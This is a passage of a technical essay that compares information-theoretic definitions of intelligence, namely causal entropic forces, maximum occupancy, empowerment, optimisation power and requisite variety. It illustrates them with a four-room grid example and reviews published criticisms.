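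Wissner-Gross offers computer Go as further evidence, saying that the best programs of the time tried to maximise their future options. This is misleading, because those programs played out large numbers of random games from a position and favoured the moves that led to the most wins, not the moves that kept the most options open.

In Edge's *Intelligence As a Property*, Wissner-Gross argues that scientists should stop treating intelligence as a static property. He thinks walking upright, using tools and cooperating are side effects of a drive for freedom of action, and that this drive is a process that exists only over an extended time. However, a property can take time to observe. Fuel economy is a property of a car, although nobody can measure it without driving some distance.

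The simulations could at most show that the force is enough to produce a few kinds of behaviour, which other drives can produce too. Engineers have long balanced poles with controllers whose explicit goal is to keep the pole upright, so we can't tell from the balancing alone which drive is responsible. To show that intelligence *is* the pursuit of possible futures, Wissner-Gross would need evidence that people and animals behave intelligently because of that drive.

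Complicated patterns that an observer might mistake for planning can also arise without foresight. Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, simulated agents that wander at random on a grid, look only at neighbouring squares, and stop while they are touching at least two others. Once they fill about 46 per cent of the grid, they form long chains that stretch across it. Agents that are placed at random and don't move need to fill about 59 per cent before their chains stretch that far.

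### Is the force zero?

Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, makes the most serious technical objection. He argues that the force in these simulations should be zero if we take the definition of path entropy literally.

Suppose a walker rolls a die before every step to choose one of six directions. Each roll adds about 2.6 bits to the entropy of her path, so ten steps add about 26 bits. The total is the same whether she starts on a hill or in a valley, because the die is the same everywhere. Kappen shows that path entropy is also the sum of what each step adds in a system whose next state depends only on its present state and new random noise. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, all starting states have the same path entropy and there is no gradient to follow.

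Gravity and hinges affect where a path goes, but not how much uncertainty each step adds. By this argument, a hanging pole has the same path entropy as an upright one, so the force would not make the cart lift it.

Walls might still produce a force that pushes the particle towards the middle of the box. Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation gives zero probability to any path that leaves the allowed region. Suppose the walker is in a corner where she can move in only two of the six directions, and she ignores any roll that would take her through a wall. Each step from there adds only 1 bit, so the corner has less path entropy than the middle of the room and the force points inwards. Kappen accepts that walls that absorb whatever hits them could also make path entropy depend on position, but he adds that the whole effect would then come from the walls.

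But Kappen points out that the walls in the simulations are elastic, so objects bounce off them. Elastic walls also fit the derivation, since an object that always bounces never leaves the region. He treats the path after each bounce as a mirror image of the path the object would have taken without the wall, and so concludes that bouncing doesn't affect the entropy.

Whether he is right depends on what counts as part of a path. Suppose a ball lies one metre from a wall. A gentle kick away from the wall moves it one metre in a second. A hard kick towards the wall moves it three metres in the same time, one metre to the wall and two metres back. Either way, it ends up two metres from the wall. If we record only its position, the wall has merged two outcomes into one and reduced the entropy. If we also record its speed, the outcomes remain distinct, because the ball is moving three times as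 fast after the hard kick.

Wissner-Gross and Freer define paths by both position and momentum, so Kappen's argument seems to cover their bounded regions. A program that recorded only positions could still push a particle towards the centre of the box, but it would use a different quantity from the one in their paper.

Kappen allows that his objection might not apply to the tool and cooperation puzzles. If the calculation leaves out some parts of the system, the next step may depend on those parts, and the entropies no longer add up so simply. But Wissner-Gross and Freer say they measure path diversity over all the parts. Another possibility is to treat time as continuous. The path entropy then becomes infinite, and Kappen suggests replacing it with a comparison between the system's motion and some reference motion. That could produce a force, but the paper doesn't specify a reference motion.

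The simulated pole did go up, but the published definition may not explain why. The explanation could lie in how the software estimated the entropy. Independent attempts to rebuild the experiment don't settle this question. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Entropic Forces* lists one programmer's version of the particle in a box, with a warning that it cannot reproduce the result reliably. The particle's calculated direction is the opposite of the expected one, which the programmer attributes to an error in the code. 1a-insec's *Notes On Entropic Forcing*, however, reports a particle that moves to the centre and roughly stays there.

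Both versions score where random walks end, rather than the whole paths. Walks that start near a wall end closer together, so this method can produce a push towards the centre even when path entropy is the same everywhere. Even complete success with this method would therefore not answer Kappen's objection.

### Later versions of the drive

Researchers have since proposed similar drives that avoid some of these problems. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent acts to make its future actions and states as varied as possible. The agent's choices can supply the randomness, so the drive works even in deterministic surroundings.

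In the four-room example, an agent in the hall with five steps left has 16 possible paths. It can enter one of three rooms at any of the five steps, or wait throughout. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* gives the general rule that the entropy of a branching set of paths is highest when they are all equally likely, which here gives 4 bits. Since 13 of the 16 paths begin with waiting, an agent that maximises this entropy waits at the first step with probability 13/16. It will probably enter a room before its time is up, and is equally likely to enter any of the three.

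In simulations where they need energy to stay alive, agents that follow the principle explore widely and avoid dying, because a dead agent has no further paths. This is evidence for part of Wissner-Gross's idea, that an agent can look after itself without anyone rewarding it for survival.

The same simulations expose a weakness, however. When the agents give more weight to variety in what happens to them, rather than in what they do, they are drawn to a room full of random noise. Agents that look further ahead spend less time in the room because they cannot count on finding energy there. Noise makes the future varied without giving an agent any control over it.

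The tool puzzle raises a similar doubt, because freeing the trapped disc would add to the path entropy even if the large disc could never touch it. Empowerment is one attempt to exclude such noise, since it counts only the differences that an agent's actions make to what it later observes. But seeking control can lead to different behaviour from seeking variety. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which extends the occupancy principle to agents that see only part of their world, reports that empowerment agents in a grid with two food sources tend to stay at one, where they have more control.

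In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) use a drive that requires no noise. They measure how fast a tiny disturbance would grow if the agent's actions didn't respond to it. The disturbance grows fast when a pole is nearly upright, because a slight nudge turns into a fall. The agent seeks out such unstable states and uses feedback to stay in them. With no other motivation, a simulated humanoid learned to get up and remain upright. Shah and Tiomkin report that earlier goal-free methods failed to do this.

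This is better evidence than the cart and pole that useful movement can emerge without a specified goal. Kappen's argument doesn't apply here, because disturbances grow faster in some states than in others even when the noise is the same everywhere. But the evidence supports a drive towards unstable, controllable states, which is narrower than a drive towards more futures of every kind. The researchers still had to choose a horizon and a penalty for effort, and they looked for behaviour they already considered useful.

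### Invented physics

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the theory in a May 2013 New Yorker article, which Davis lists in *Writings for a general audience* as "A Grand Unified Theory of Everything". The science writer Philip Ball first objected to their criticisms, then partly changed his mind. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) reports their complaint that the physics is made up, since real particles don't appear to behave this way. Gas molecules, for example, spread through a box rather than hovering in the middle.

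Ball defends the physics as a "what if" exercise. Physicists often invent a law to see what follows, and he thinks this law was a reasonable one to try because others had already proposed that systems produce entropy as fast as they can. He also quotes Davis's suggestion that the dispute is partly a matter of taste. Physicists like a simple equation that yields something resembling intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers care more about how much a theory explains or how well a program performs.

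Ball's defence justifies the paper as an exploration, but not as an explanation. In an earlier account of the work, Ball himself noted that the particles have no real reason to obey the force, which the researchers simply imposed. Thermodynamics explains why a rubber band contracts, but not why a disc would move according to the variety of its futures over the next few seconds, unless something works out those futures and pushes the disc accordingly. In an animal, that something would presumably be a brain, and the theory would then be about what brains compute.

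Ball largely came to agree with Marcus and Davis's charge of overreach after watching the Entropica video. He asked whether the software had made money or had only done well in a simple simulation, and what "tool use" by discs could possibly do for agriculture. He still thought the paper itself was interesting and quite sober.

Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, complains instead that he had already published the main relations in 2004, in a model of particles that form an elastic body. The formulas look alike, but Canessa's entropy is calculated over the states a system can be in, whereas Wissner-Gross and Freer's is calculated over its future paths. Their theory is a candidate for a theory of intelligence because it involves looking ahead. Canessa's comment bears more on who deserves credit than on whether the theory is true.

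### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics can also argue that the wider theory is circular. If we can always say afterwards that a clever choice left more options open, then no choice could count against the theory.

In his talk, Wissner-Gross compares goal seeking to an investment that ties up money now to provide more wealth later. The comparison is fair, but whether pursuing a goal increases someone's options depends on the time horizon. A year after starting medical school, the future surgeon has fewer careers open to her than the mathematics student. After twenty years, her income and her freedom to work almost anywhere may give her more choices than he has. If she fails her exams instead, we can say that she narrowed her future by choosing medicine. Someone who picks the horizon after seeing the result can therefore describe every good decision as an attempt to gain more options.

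The equation is not circular, because once researchers have fixed the system, the noise, the strength of the force and the horizon, it makes predictions that can fail. Some of these predictions do fail as descriptions of intelligence. For example, suppose the horizon is twenty moves in a game of chess, and a player can either checkmate her opponent now or let the game continue. Checkmate leaves no further moves, so a drive towards more possible futures favours playing on, while any competent player would end the game.

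A defender could reply that the system should include the rest of the player's life, since winning now leaves her free to do something else with her evening. But in a game with nothing at stake, she could free her evening just as quickly by resigning.

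## How can the options an agent controls be measured?

A working lift with eight buttons takes each passenger to the floor she picks. In a faulty lift, the buttons do nothing and the lift stops at one of the eight floors at random. If passengers in the working lift pick each floor equally often, the arrival floors have the same entropy in both lifts, 3 bits, even though only the passengers in the working lift control where they end up.

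Unlike a measure based on the variety of possible futures, empowerment can distinguish the two lifts, because it includes only the variety that an agent can produce through its own actions and then observe. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 and developed it in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008).

### Many outcomes, each under control

Let A be the agent's action and S′ what it observes afterwards. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the number of bits that knowing the action tells us, on average, about the observation. Empowerment is the largest value this can take:

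Empowerment = max I(A; S′)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on the available actions. Engineers call this quantity channel capacity, the most information that a noisy channel, such as a telephone line, can carry reliably. Here the agent's actions are the channel's input and its later observations are the output.

Mutual information is a difference between two entropies:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

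H(S′) is the entropy of what the agent might observe, which is large when many outcomes are possible. H(S′|A) is the uncertainty left once we know the agent's action, which is small when each action has a predictable outcome. Subtracting the second from the first gives 3 − 0 = 3 bits for the working lift and 3 − 3 = 0 bits for the faulty one.

Because empowerment is a maximum, it doesn't depend on the agent's habits. The traveller who always goes home on Fridays still has twenty trains to choose from, so her empowerment is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

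When nothing is random, H(S′|A) is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about, as Salge, Glackin and Polani show in *Empowerment* (2013). In the four-room example, an agent in the hall can be in room A, room B, room C or the hall one step later, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At the start it has two moves, which gives 1 bit. In any room it can only stay, so it has 0 bits.

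An agent driven by empowerment alone moves to the place within reach where its empowerment is highest. Like the agent that followed path entropy, it goes left and then stays in the hall forever. The calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to make any of its four moves, but it makes the same one every time. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses this distinction between the actions used to define empowerment and the actions an agent takes to seek it.

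Empowerment and path entropy differ once the doors become unreliable. Suppose the agent can no longer wait in the hall, and every door leads to A, B or C with equal probability. The agent still has three possible futures, with an entropy of about 1.58 bits, but its choice of door doesn't affect which room it reaches, so its empowerment is zero. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which each door leads to its own room eight times in ten and to each of the others one time in ten.

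| Doors in the hall | Entropy of the outcome | Uncertainty left after the choice | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, waiting allowed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reliable, no waiting | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Right room 8 times in 10, no waiting | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Random room, no waiting | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

In the halfway case, the agent loses more than half of its empowerment because it ends up in the wrong room one time in five.

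### A maze and a pole

The first demonstration of empowerment, described by Salge and colleagues, used a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent could move one square in any of four directions or stay put, and it observed only its own position. For each square, the researchers counted how many squares the agent could reach from there in five moves. Empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares).

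This follows from the definition. The more interesting finding was that squares with high empowerment also tended to have a shorter average distance to the other squares in the maze. An agent looking only five moves ahead could therefore find places that were central to the whole maze. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows how general this pattern is. It fails when something important lies beyond the agent's horizon, such as a box the agent could push if it were near enough.

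Klyubin and colleagues then tried the pole on a cart, which their agent could push left or right with a fixed force at each step. To score a state, they worked out where each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes would leave the pole, and sorted the final angles into 101 equal bands. They told the agent nothing about keeping the pole up. It balanced the pole by looking one step ahead and choosing the push that led to the state with the higher expected empowerment.

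If the pole starts too far from upright, it falls onto the cart whatever the agent does. All sequences of pushes then end at the same angle, so empowerment is zero. Near the top, different pushes send the pole to different places. Kappen objected that path entropy leaves no gradient to follow when noise is equal everywhere. His objection doesn't apply here, because the agent compares how much difference its pushes make, which depends on the pole's angle.

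By this measure, a pole that leans slightly while swinging back towards the top scores up to 0.07 bits more than an upright one. The agent never settles in such a state because no sequence of its pushes can bring the pole there and keep it there.

Klyubin and colleagues admit that they could have picked a task on which their agent would fail, such as letting the pole drop to the right. They argue that an upright pole is a good starting point when the task is still unknown, because an agent can easily let it fall to the right but can't easily lift a fallen pole. Salge and colleagues note that once a task is chosen, an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek the desired state unless that state is highly empowered. The agent in the hall would therefore stay there even if a prize were put in room B.

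### Rewarding variety instead of potential

An agent can have a great deal of empowerment while doing very little. The maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for the variety of what it goes on to do. In the version that Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues give in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), the value of a state s is

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

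E is the average over the paths the agent may follow, and the sum runs over all future steps t. H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at step t, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of what happens after that action. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue for entropy from a few requirements. Taking a rare path should add more than taking a common one, the amount should change smoothly with probability, and the total for a two-step path should equal the sum for its steps. For example, if the first step has probability 1/4 and adds 2 bits, and the second has probability 1/2 and adds 1 bit, the whole path has probability 1/8 and adds 3 bits. They prove that only the logarithm meets these requirements.

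In the four-room example, the agent again waits in the hall for a while and then leaves. If γ is 0.9, it waits with probability 0.77 at each step and enters a room on about its fourth step on average. If γ is 0.99, the probability of waiting rises to 0.96 and the agent enters a room on about its 24th step on average. The best policy under this formula gives every available action some probability, so the agent always leaves eventually. Fatal actions also get some probability, although a patient agent will choose them very rarely.

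The random doors show that this measure is far from a measure of control. When every door leads to a random room and the agent cannot wait, its choice among three doors has an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the hall has a positive value even though all the doors do the same thing. If β equals α, the random room adds another 1.58 bits. By the same reasoning, a panel of a hundred dead buttons would be worth visiting, unless the designer decided that pressing a dead button doesn't count as a separate action.

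In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulations, agents that sought variety often behaved in ways that looked purposeful. One such agent, which needed energy to stay alive, explored widely but went straight to the nearest food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time beside one food source, even when it made enough random moves to match the first agent's chances of survival.

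In another simulation, a mouse had to get past a cat to eat. A mouse that followed the occupancy principle would approach the cat, lead it around an obstacle and then reach the unguarded food. It circled in each direction about equally often. A mouse rewarded only for being alive came to favour the clockwise route, taking it up to 90 per cent of the time.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' agent differed most clearly from an empowerment agent when each controlled a pole on a cart. Their agent swung the pole from side to side, which they compare to dancing, while the empowerment agent kept it close to upright. Their agent also learned to stand, walk, jump and spin in a simulated four-legged body, without any reward.

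The occupancy agents behaved with more variety because the formula rewards variety and the other agents had no reason to seek it. Their behaviour was also orderly, largely because of the conditions that ended a run. The cart's run ended for good if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees, and the four-legged body's ended if it fell over. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that such dead ends, together with internal states like hunger, are critical for interesting behaviour. If the cart had the same five actions available whatever happened to the pole, and β were zero, every state would have the same value and the agent would push at random. The researchers didn't have to specify a goal, but they gave the agent something to avoid when they chose what would end a run.

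The weight β has a similar influence. One agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time when β was zero, and nearly always when β equalled α. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism. But the pet's position was part of the state whose variety the agent was maximising, so the agent favoured a wandering pet for the same reason it would favour a room full of noise.

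### How far ahead?

Nobody can state how many options an agent has without first choosing a horizon. Klyubin and colleagues call it the main free variable of their model. In the four-room example, the choice changes which place scores highest:

| Horizon and what the agent observes | Start | Hall | Any room |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, final place | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two steps, final place | 2.32 | 2 | 0 |
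| Five steps, final place | 2.32 | 2 | 0 |
| Five steps, whole route | 3.81 | 4 | 0 |

With two steps, an agent at the start can reach room D as well as everything reachable from the hall, so it has five possible final places, compared with four from the hall. If we count whole routes over five steps, the hall again has the higher count, because the agent can enter each room at five different times.

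The horizon can also change what an agent does. Suppose room A contains a lamp that the agent can set to any of 16 levels of brightness in a single step. An agent that looks one step ahead now finds 4 bits in room A and only 2 in the hall, so it enters room A and can never leave. An agent that looks two steps ahead can reach 19 outcomes from the hall (the 16 lamp levels, room B, room C and the hall itself), or 4.25 bits, so it stays there.

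A horizon can be too long. Within 100 moves, the agent in the maze can reach all 100 squares from any starting square. Every square then scores log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer one over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that nothing in the world stands out to them.

Long horizons also require much more computation. An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences of five moves, but nearly ten million sequences of ten. In the experiment with two food sources in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, the empowerment agent stayed near one source while the occupancy agent visited both. The sources were eight moves apart, in opposite corners of a 5-by-5 grid, but the empowerment agent could look only five moves ahead. The researchers left out a ten-move horizon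 because of the computation it required. The empowerment agent's preference for one source may therefore have as much to do with its short horizon as with its objective of maximizing control.

### What counts as a different outcome?

Counting options in bits also ignores how much they matter. A lamp with sixteen brightness levels adds more bits than a choice of four places to be, but hardly anyone would give up three possible careers to control a lamp's brightness. The brightness levels add no bits if the agent can't tell them apart.

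Salge and colleagues report an experiment that isolates this effect. An agent moved around a grid with a box in the middle. When it could push the box but not perceive it, every square had the same empowerment. When it could also perceive the box, squares near the box had higher empowerment. The agent's actions had the same effects on the world in both cases, and only its observations differed. When the box was fixed in place, squares near it had lower empowerment because it blocked the agent's way, whether or not the agent could perceive it.

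A pole's angle varies continuously, so a perfectly precise sensor could distinguish infinitely many outcomes and empowerment could be infinite. Klyubin and colleagues avoided this by sorting angles into 101 bands. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead adds noise to the observation and uses a sensor that picks out the parts of the state the agent is supposed to control. In both cases, the researchers decide which differences matter before they calculate empowerment.

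Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that a machine that maximises a person's empowerment can serve her goals badly. When choosing between two interfaces for her, it can pick one that gives her influence over a vast number of details that none of her goals depends on, instead of one that lets her achieve every goal she might have.

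They compare empowerment with a measure that starts from a list of possible goals. This measure takes the probability that the person would achieve each goal if she tried, raises each probability to a chosen power, adds the results and takes the logarithm of the sum. If there are four goals, one for being in each of the four rooms, the start scores 2 bits, the hall 1.58 and room A 0, with or without the lamp. In simulations of random environments, the measures that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared were correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

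The list of goals solves the lamp problem, but it removes the main attraction of empowerment, that nobody had to say what the agent might want.

### What does the agent know?

Empowerment also depends on whose knowledge the calculation uses. Suppose somebody reshuffles where the three doors in the hall lead every morning and posts a notice of the new destinations. An agent that must go through a door has 1.58 bits of empowerment if it reads the notice and none if it doesn't. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* explains that an agent can use empowerment to choose its actions only if it can distinguish between states of its surroundings.

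Klyubin and colleagues tested this idea on a real robot dog, which lay on a desk, tilted its head and measured the distance to whatever was in front. For part of the time they placed a book there, which changed how the tilt affected the reading. They then searched for a two-state memory that would increase the robot's empowerment. The best memories generally tracked whether the book was there. This is one of the more persuasive results in favour of empowerment, because a measure based only on the robot's own actions and readings produced a memory of something useful about the world.

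The score also depends on whether the agent can adjust its plan as it goes. Suppose the agent is waiting in the hall again, but can read the notice only after waiting one step. If it must fix its next two moves in advance, it can choose only between staying in the hall and ending up in a random room, which gives 1 bit. If it can read the notice before its second move, it can choose any of the four places, which gives 2 bits. Most of the early studies assumed plans fixed in advance because the calculation is easier. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let the agent respond to what it sees, which can raise the score but never lower it.

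An agent can also be wrong about its options. If someone swaps the labels on the doors, so that the door marked A leads to room B, B to C and C to A, an agent that trusts the labels will end up in the wrong room every time. But empowerment calculated from where the doors actually lead doesn't change, because each door still leads reliably to a different room.

### Motives and definitions

Most of this work concerns what agents want rather than what intelligence is. Klyubin and colleagues propose empowerment as a possible "universal utility" that organisms of every kind might have reason to seek. Sugar lets a bacterium reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. They doubt that any animal calculates empowerment directly. They suggest it is more plausible that evolution has favoured behaviour that roughly preserves empowerment,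 and has built that behaviour into specific drives such as hunger and avoiding pain.

Salge and colleagues divide this into three hypotheses: that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, that evolution tends to increase empowerment, and that empowerment can give artificial agents a motive that helps with many later tasks. They regard none of these as established. Klyubin and colleagues evolved simulated sensors that suited an agent's position, but they selected the sensors for empowerment, so the result can't show that natural selection increases empowerment. As a better test, Salge and colleagues suggest evolving agents for some other objective and seeing whether their empowerment still rises.

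Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, also treat empowerment as a motive, but derive it from the need to stay alive. A dead agent has no empowerment, and an agent with many ways to act has more ways to recover from damage. They add that seeking empowerment over a short period will generally lead to different actions from seeking it over a long one, and propose that agents consider several periods at once. Their paper offers an argument and a plan for simulations, but no evidence yet that such agents do better.

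Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues come closer to a claim about intelligence when they write that "a major goal of intelligence" is to occupy the space of possible paths. Kiefer, in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (2025), explains that on this view an animal eats so that it can go on exploring, whereas the usual view is that it is curious because curiosity leads to food. But having this goal doesn't define intelligence, because a clumsy animal could have the same goal as a clever one.

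A further problem with empowerment as a definition of intelligence is that it ignores the agent's skill. Klyubin and colleagues describe the calculation as removing an agent's controller and studying the body that remains, which they call an "empty shell". An expert and a novice flying the same aeroplane therefore have the same empowerment, because the aeroplane can go to the same places whoever is flying it, even though the novice may not know how to get there. This is a more exact version of the problem of the dull heir and the brilliant prisoner.

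*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the whole system of agent, body and surroundings, and proposes measuring how much empowerment the system gets per joule of energy. This allows a fair comparison between two robots, but better motors could raise a robot's score without any change to its control program.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, defines intelligence as the capacity, with limited resources, to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness in a range of environments. Empowerment contributes to the control part of this definition. He considers control necessary but not sufficient, because a system can have large effects on the world while destroying its own chances of survival.

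His toy example has three agents, whose survival depends on one hidden bit of information that comes mixed with an irrelevant one. The first agent learns the bit that matters, the second memorises every combination and the third learns only the irrelevant bit. The first two do equally well in training. Across 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant detail, the first succeeds 100 per cent of the time, the second 54 per cent and the third zero.

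These agents differ in what they have learned, and counting their available actions wouldn't capture that difference. To score them, however, Djordjevic has to define success. He accepts that physics alone can't provide the definition, and that for artificial systems it may have to come from goals that someone else has set.

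## Does pursuing a goal eliminate options?

An agent that wants to be in room A has to give up the other rooms to get there, much as the future surgeon gives up other careers. If pursuing a goal always has this effect, the two definitions of intelligence contradict each other, because the better an agent is at achieving goals, the fewer options it will have left.

### How small is the target?

One well-known measure of goal pursuit seems to support this view. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of all possible outcomes. He counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one a process reached, and divides by the total number of outcomes. The smaller this share, the smaller the target the process has hit. A logarithm turns the share into bits:

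optimisation = log₂ (1 ÷ share of outcomes at least as good)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, a share of 1/4, so the agent scores 2 bits. Each further bit halves that share. *Optimization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives a score of about 19.9 bits for a result that would take a million random tries to match.

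In the four-room example, suppose the four rooms count equally. An agent that wants only room A scores 2 bits for reaching it, because it has hit one outcome in four. An agent that would be satisfied with either A or B scores only 1 bit for reaching one of them, and an agent that likes all the rooms equally scores 0 bits wherever it ends up. On this measure, a process that doesn't favour some outcomes over others hasn't optimised anything.

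But the narrowing applies only to things the agent cares about. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that will either save or destroy the world, and nobody knows which way it is set. Someone who forces the switch into the safe position removes 1 bit of uncertainty about it. The second law of thermodynamics requires her to add at least as much disorder somewhere else, perhaps as a little waste heat, but she doesn't care where the heat goes. Similarly, the future surgeon may know exactly which hospital she wants to work in but have no idea what she will eat tonight.

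### What would have happened anyway?

Yudkowsky's measure needs a baseline, because an outcome is improbable only relative to what would have happened without optimisation. The baseline could count the rooms equally, or it could be an agent that chooses doors at random. The random agent goes left half the time, and from the hall it ends up in room A a third of the time, since it chooses again if it waits. Its chance of reaching room A is therefore 1/6, so an agent that gets there on purpose scores log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

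| What the agent wants and gets | Bits if rooms count equally | Bits against random doors |
|---|---|---|
| Room A only | 2 | 2.58 |
| Room D only | 2 | 1 |
| Either room A or room B | 1 | 1.58 |
| Any room | 0 | 0 |

If the rooms count equally, reaching room D takes as much optimisation as reaching room A. If the baseline is instead agents that choose doors at random, reaching room D takes far less, because half of them end up there anyway.

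A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right baseline is "the entire problem", and points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A sensible baseline has to reflect that difference, so choosing one requires already knowing how hard each outcome is to achieve, which is close to what the measure was meant to show.

The same commenter imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first earns vastly more bits, so the score describes the result but doesn't show how much skill the agent needed. Yudkowsky accepts that raw bits are not the same as intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also points out that the score depends only on the order of the outcomes. Reaching the second-best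 of three outcomes earns the same number of bits whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

As with any definition based on goals, the observer has to fix the goal in advance. Otherwise she could toss a coin 30 times, claim that it was aiming for the exact sequence that came up, and credit it with 30 bits because that sequence is one of about a billion. To prevent this, Yudkowsky assumes a goal only when doing so shortens the total description of what happens. Describing the coin's supposed goal would take as long as listing the tosses, so there is no reason to assume that it has one.

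Even with the goal and the baseline fixed in advance, a high score doesn't imply that an agent has few options left, because the score measures only how rare the outcome is. Suppose an agent wants to be in the hall after five steps. An agent choosing its moves at random would have to go left, with probability 1/2, and then wait four times in a row, with probability 1/4 each time. Its chance of success is 1 in 512, so an agent that does this on purpose scores 9 bits, and each further step of waiting adds 2 more. From the hall, it can still enter any of three rooms.

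### Returning to the target

In *The ground of optimization*, the AI researcher Flint (2020) gives a different account, which focuses on how a system responds to disturbances. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting arrangements, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target arrangements, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way.

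Flint's examples of optimising systems include a team of builders in a sealed chamber with materials, food and a plan for a house. If a visitor removes some of the walls at night, the builders put up new ones the next day. Another example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone changes the estimate while the program is running, the program still arrives at about 1.414. Billiard balls rolling on a table do not form an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where the balls come to rest.

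This definition excludes a bottle cap, which was a problem case for other accounts. A cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, a tiny region compared with all the places they could otherwise go. But the water only stays where it already was, and any that spills doesn't return.

Flint's account also involves narrowing, since many starting points lead to few end points. But an agent that must recover from disturbances can benefit from having more options. The agent that wants to be in room A is a fragile optimiser, because if anyone carries it to room B, it can never get back. If every room had a door back to the start, the agent could return to room A from anywhere on the map. It would then be better at ending up in room A, and could also reach every other room at any time.

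A system can return to its target without having any options, though. A ball dropped anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom without choosing to. Flint compares this with a valley that also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If there is a barrier across the slope, the ball alone gets stuck, but the robot can lift the ball over the barrier.

The robot and the valley both reliably bring the ball to the bottom, but they also differ in what Flint calls retargetability. A programmer could make the robot carry the ball to the top instead by altering a few memory cells, while no equally small change to the valley would make the ball end up somewhere else.

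### Likely outcomes and available outcomes

The argument that goals eliminate options confuses the outcomes that are probable with those an agent could bring about. A traveller who always takes the train home on Fridays has one likely destination, but twenty are still available to her because her wish to go home doesn't affect which trains run.

The difference is easy to see in the four-room example if the agent wants to be in room A and knows how to get there:

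| Where the agent is | Where it will end up | Where it could end up |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Room A | Hall, A, B, C or D |
| Hall | Room A | Hall, A, B or C |
| Room A | Room A | Room A |

The agent's goal makes it certain from the start that it will end up in room A, even though it could still reach any of five places. It loses the other four only by going through one-way doors. An agent without a goal goes through the same doors. If it moves at random, it has only a 1 in 512 chance of still being in the hall after five steps. Similarly, a student who goes through her twenties without plans will find that some careers have closed to her.

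How quickly an agent loses its options depends on where its goal is, and may have nothing to do with how capable the agent is. An agent whose goal is room D gives up four of its five possible end points with its first move, and a more capable agent with the same goal would too.

Pursuing a goal can also temporarily increase an agent's options. When the agent moves from the start to the hall on its way to room A, the number of places it can reach in one move rises from two to four.

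This kind of gain depends on a short horizon. Anything the agent can reach from the hall, it could already have reached from the start by going through the hall. In a world without luck or time limits, an action can preserve or remove outcomes that the agent could eventually bring about, but it can't add new ones. It can only let the agent reach some of them sooner. A woman who starts saving for a house can already own one eventually, but after ten years of saving she can own one within months.

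### Why a controller needs many responses

Some goals are never finished. A gardener who wants to keep her greenhouse at 20 degrees has to do so every day, whatever the weather. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), proposed a law about such goals. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* explains that the greater the variety within a system, the better it can reduce the variety in its surroundings.

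Suppose there are eight kinds of weather, and each would produce a different temperature if the gardener always did the same thing. If she responds in the same way to two of them, she gets two different temperatures. To reach 20 degrees every day, she needs eight different responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety* expresses this as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) is the variety of responses, and V(E) is the variety that remains in whatever the controller is meant to hold steady. K is the variety that passive protection, such as a thick wall, removes without any response.

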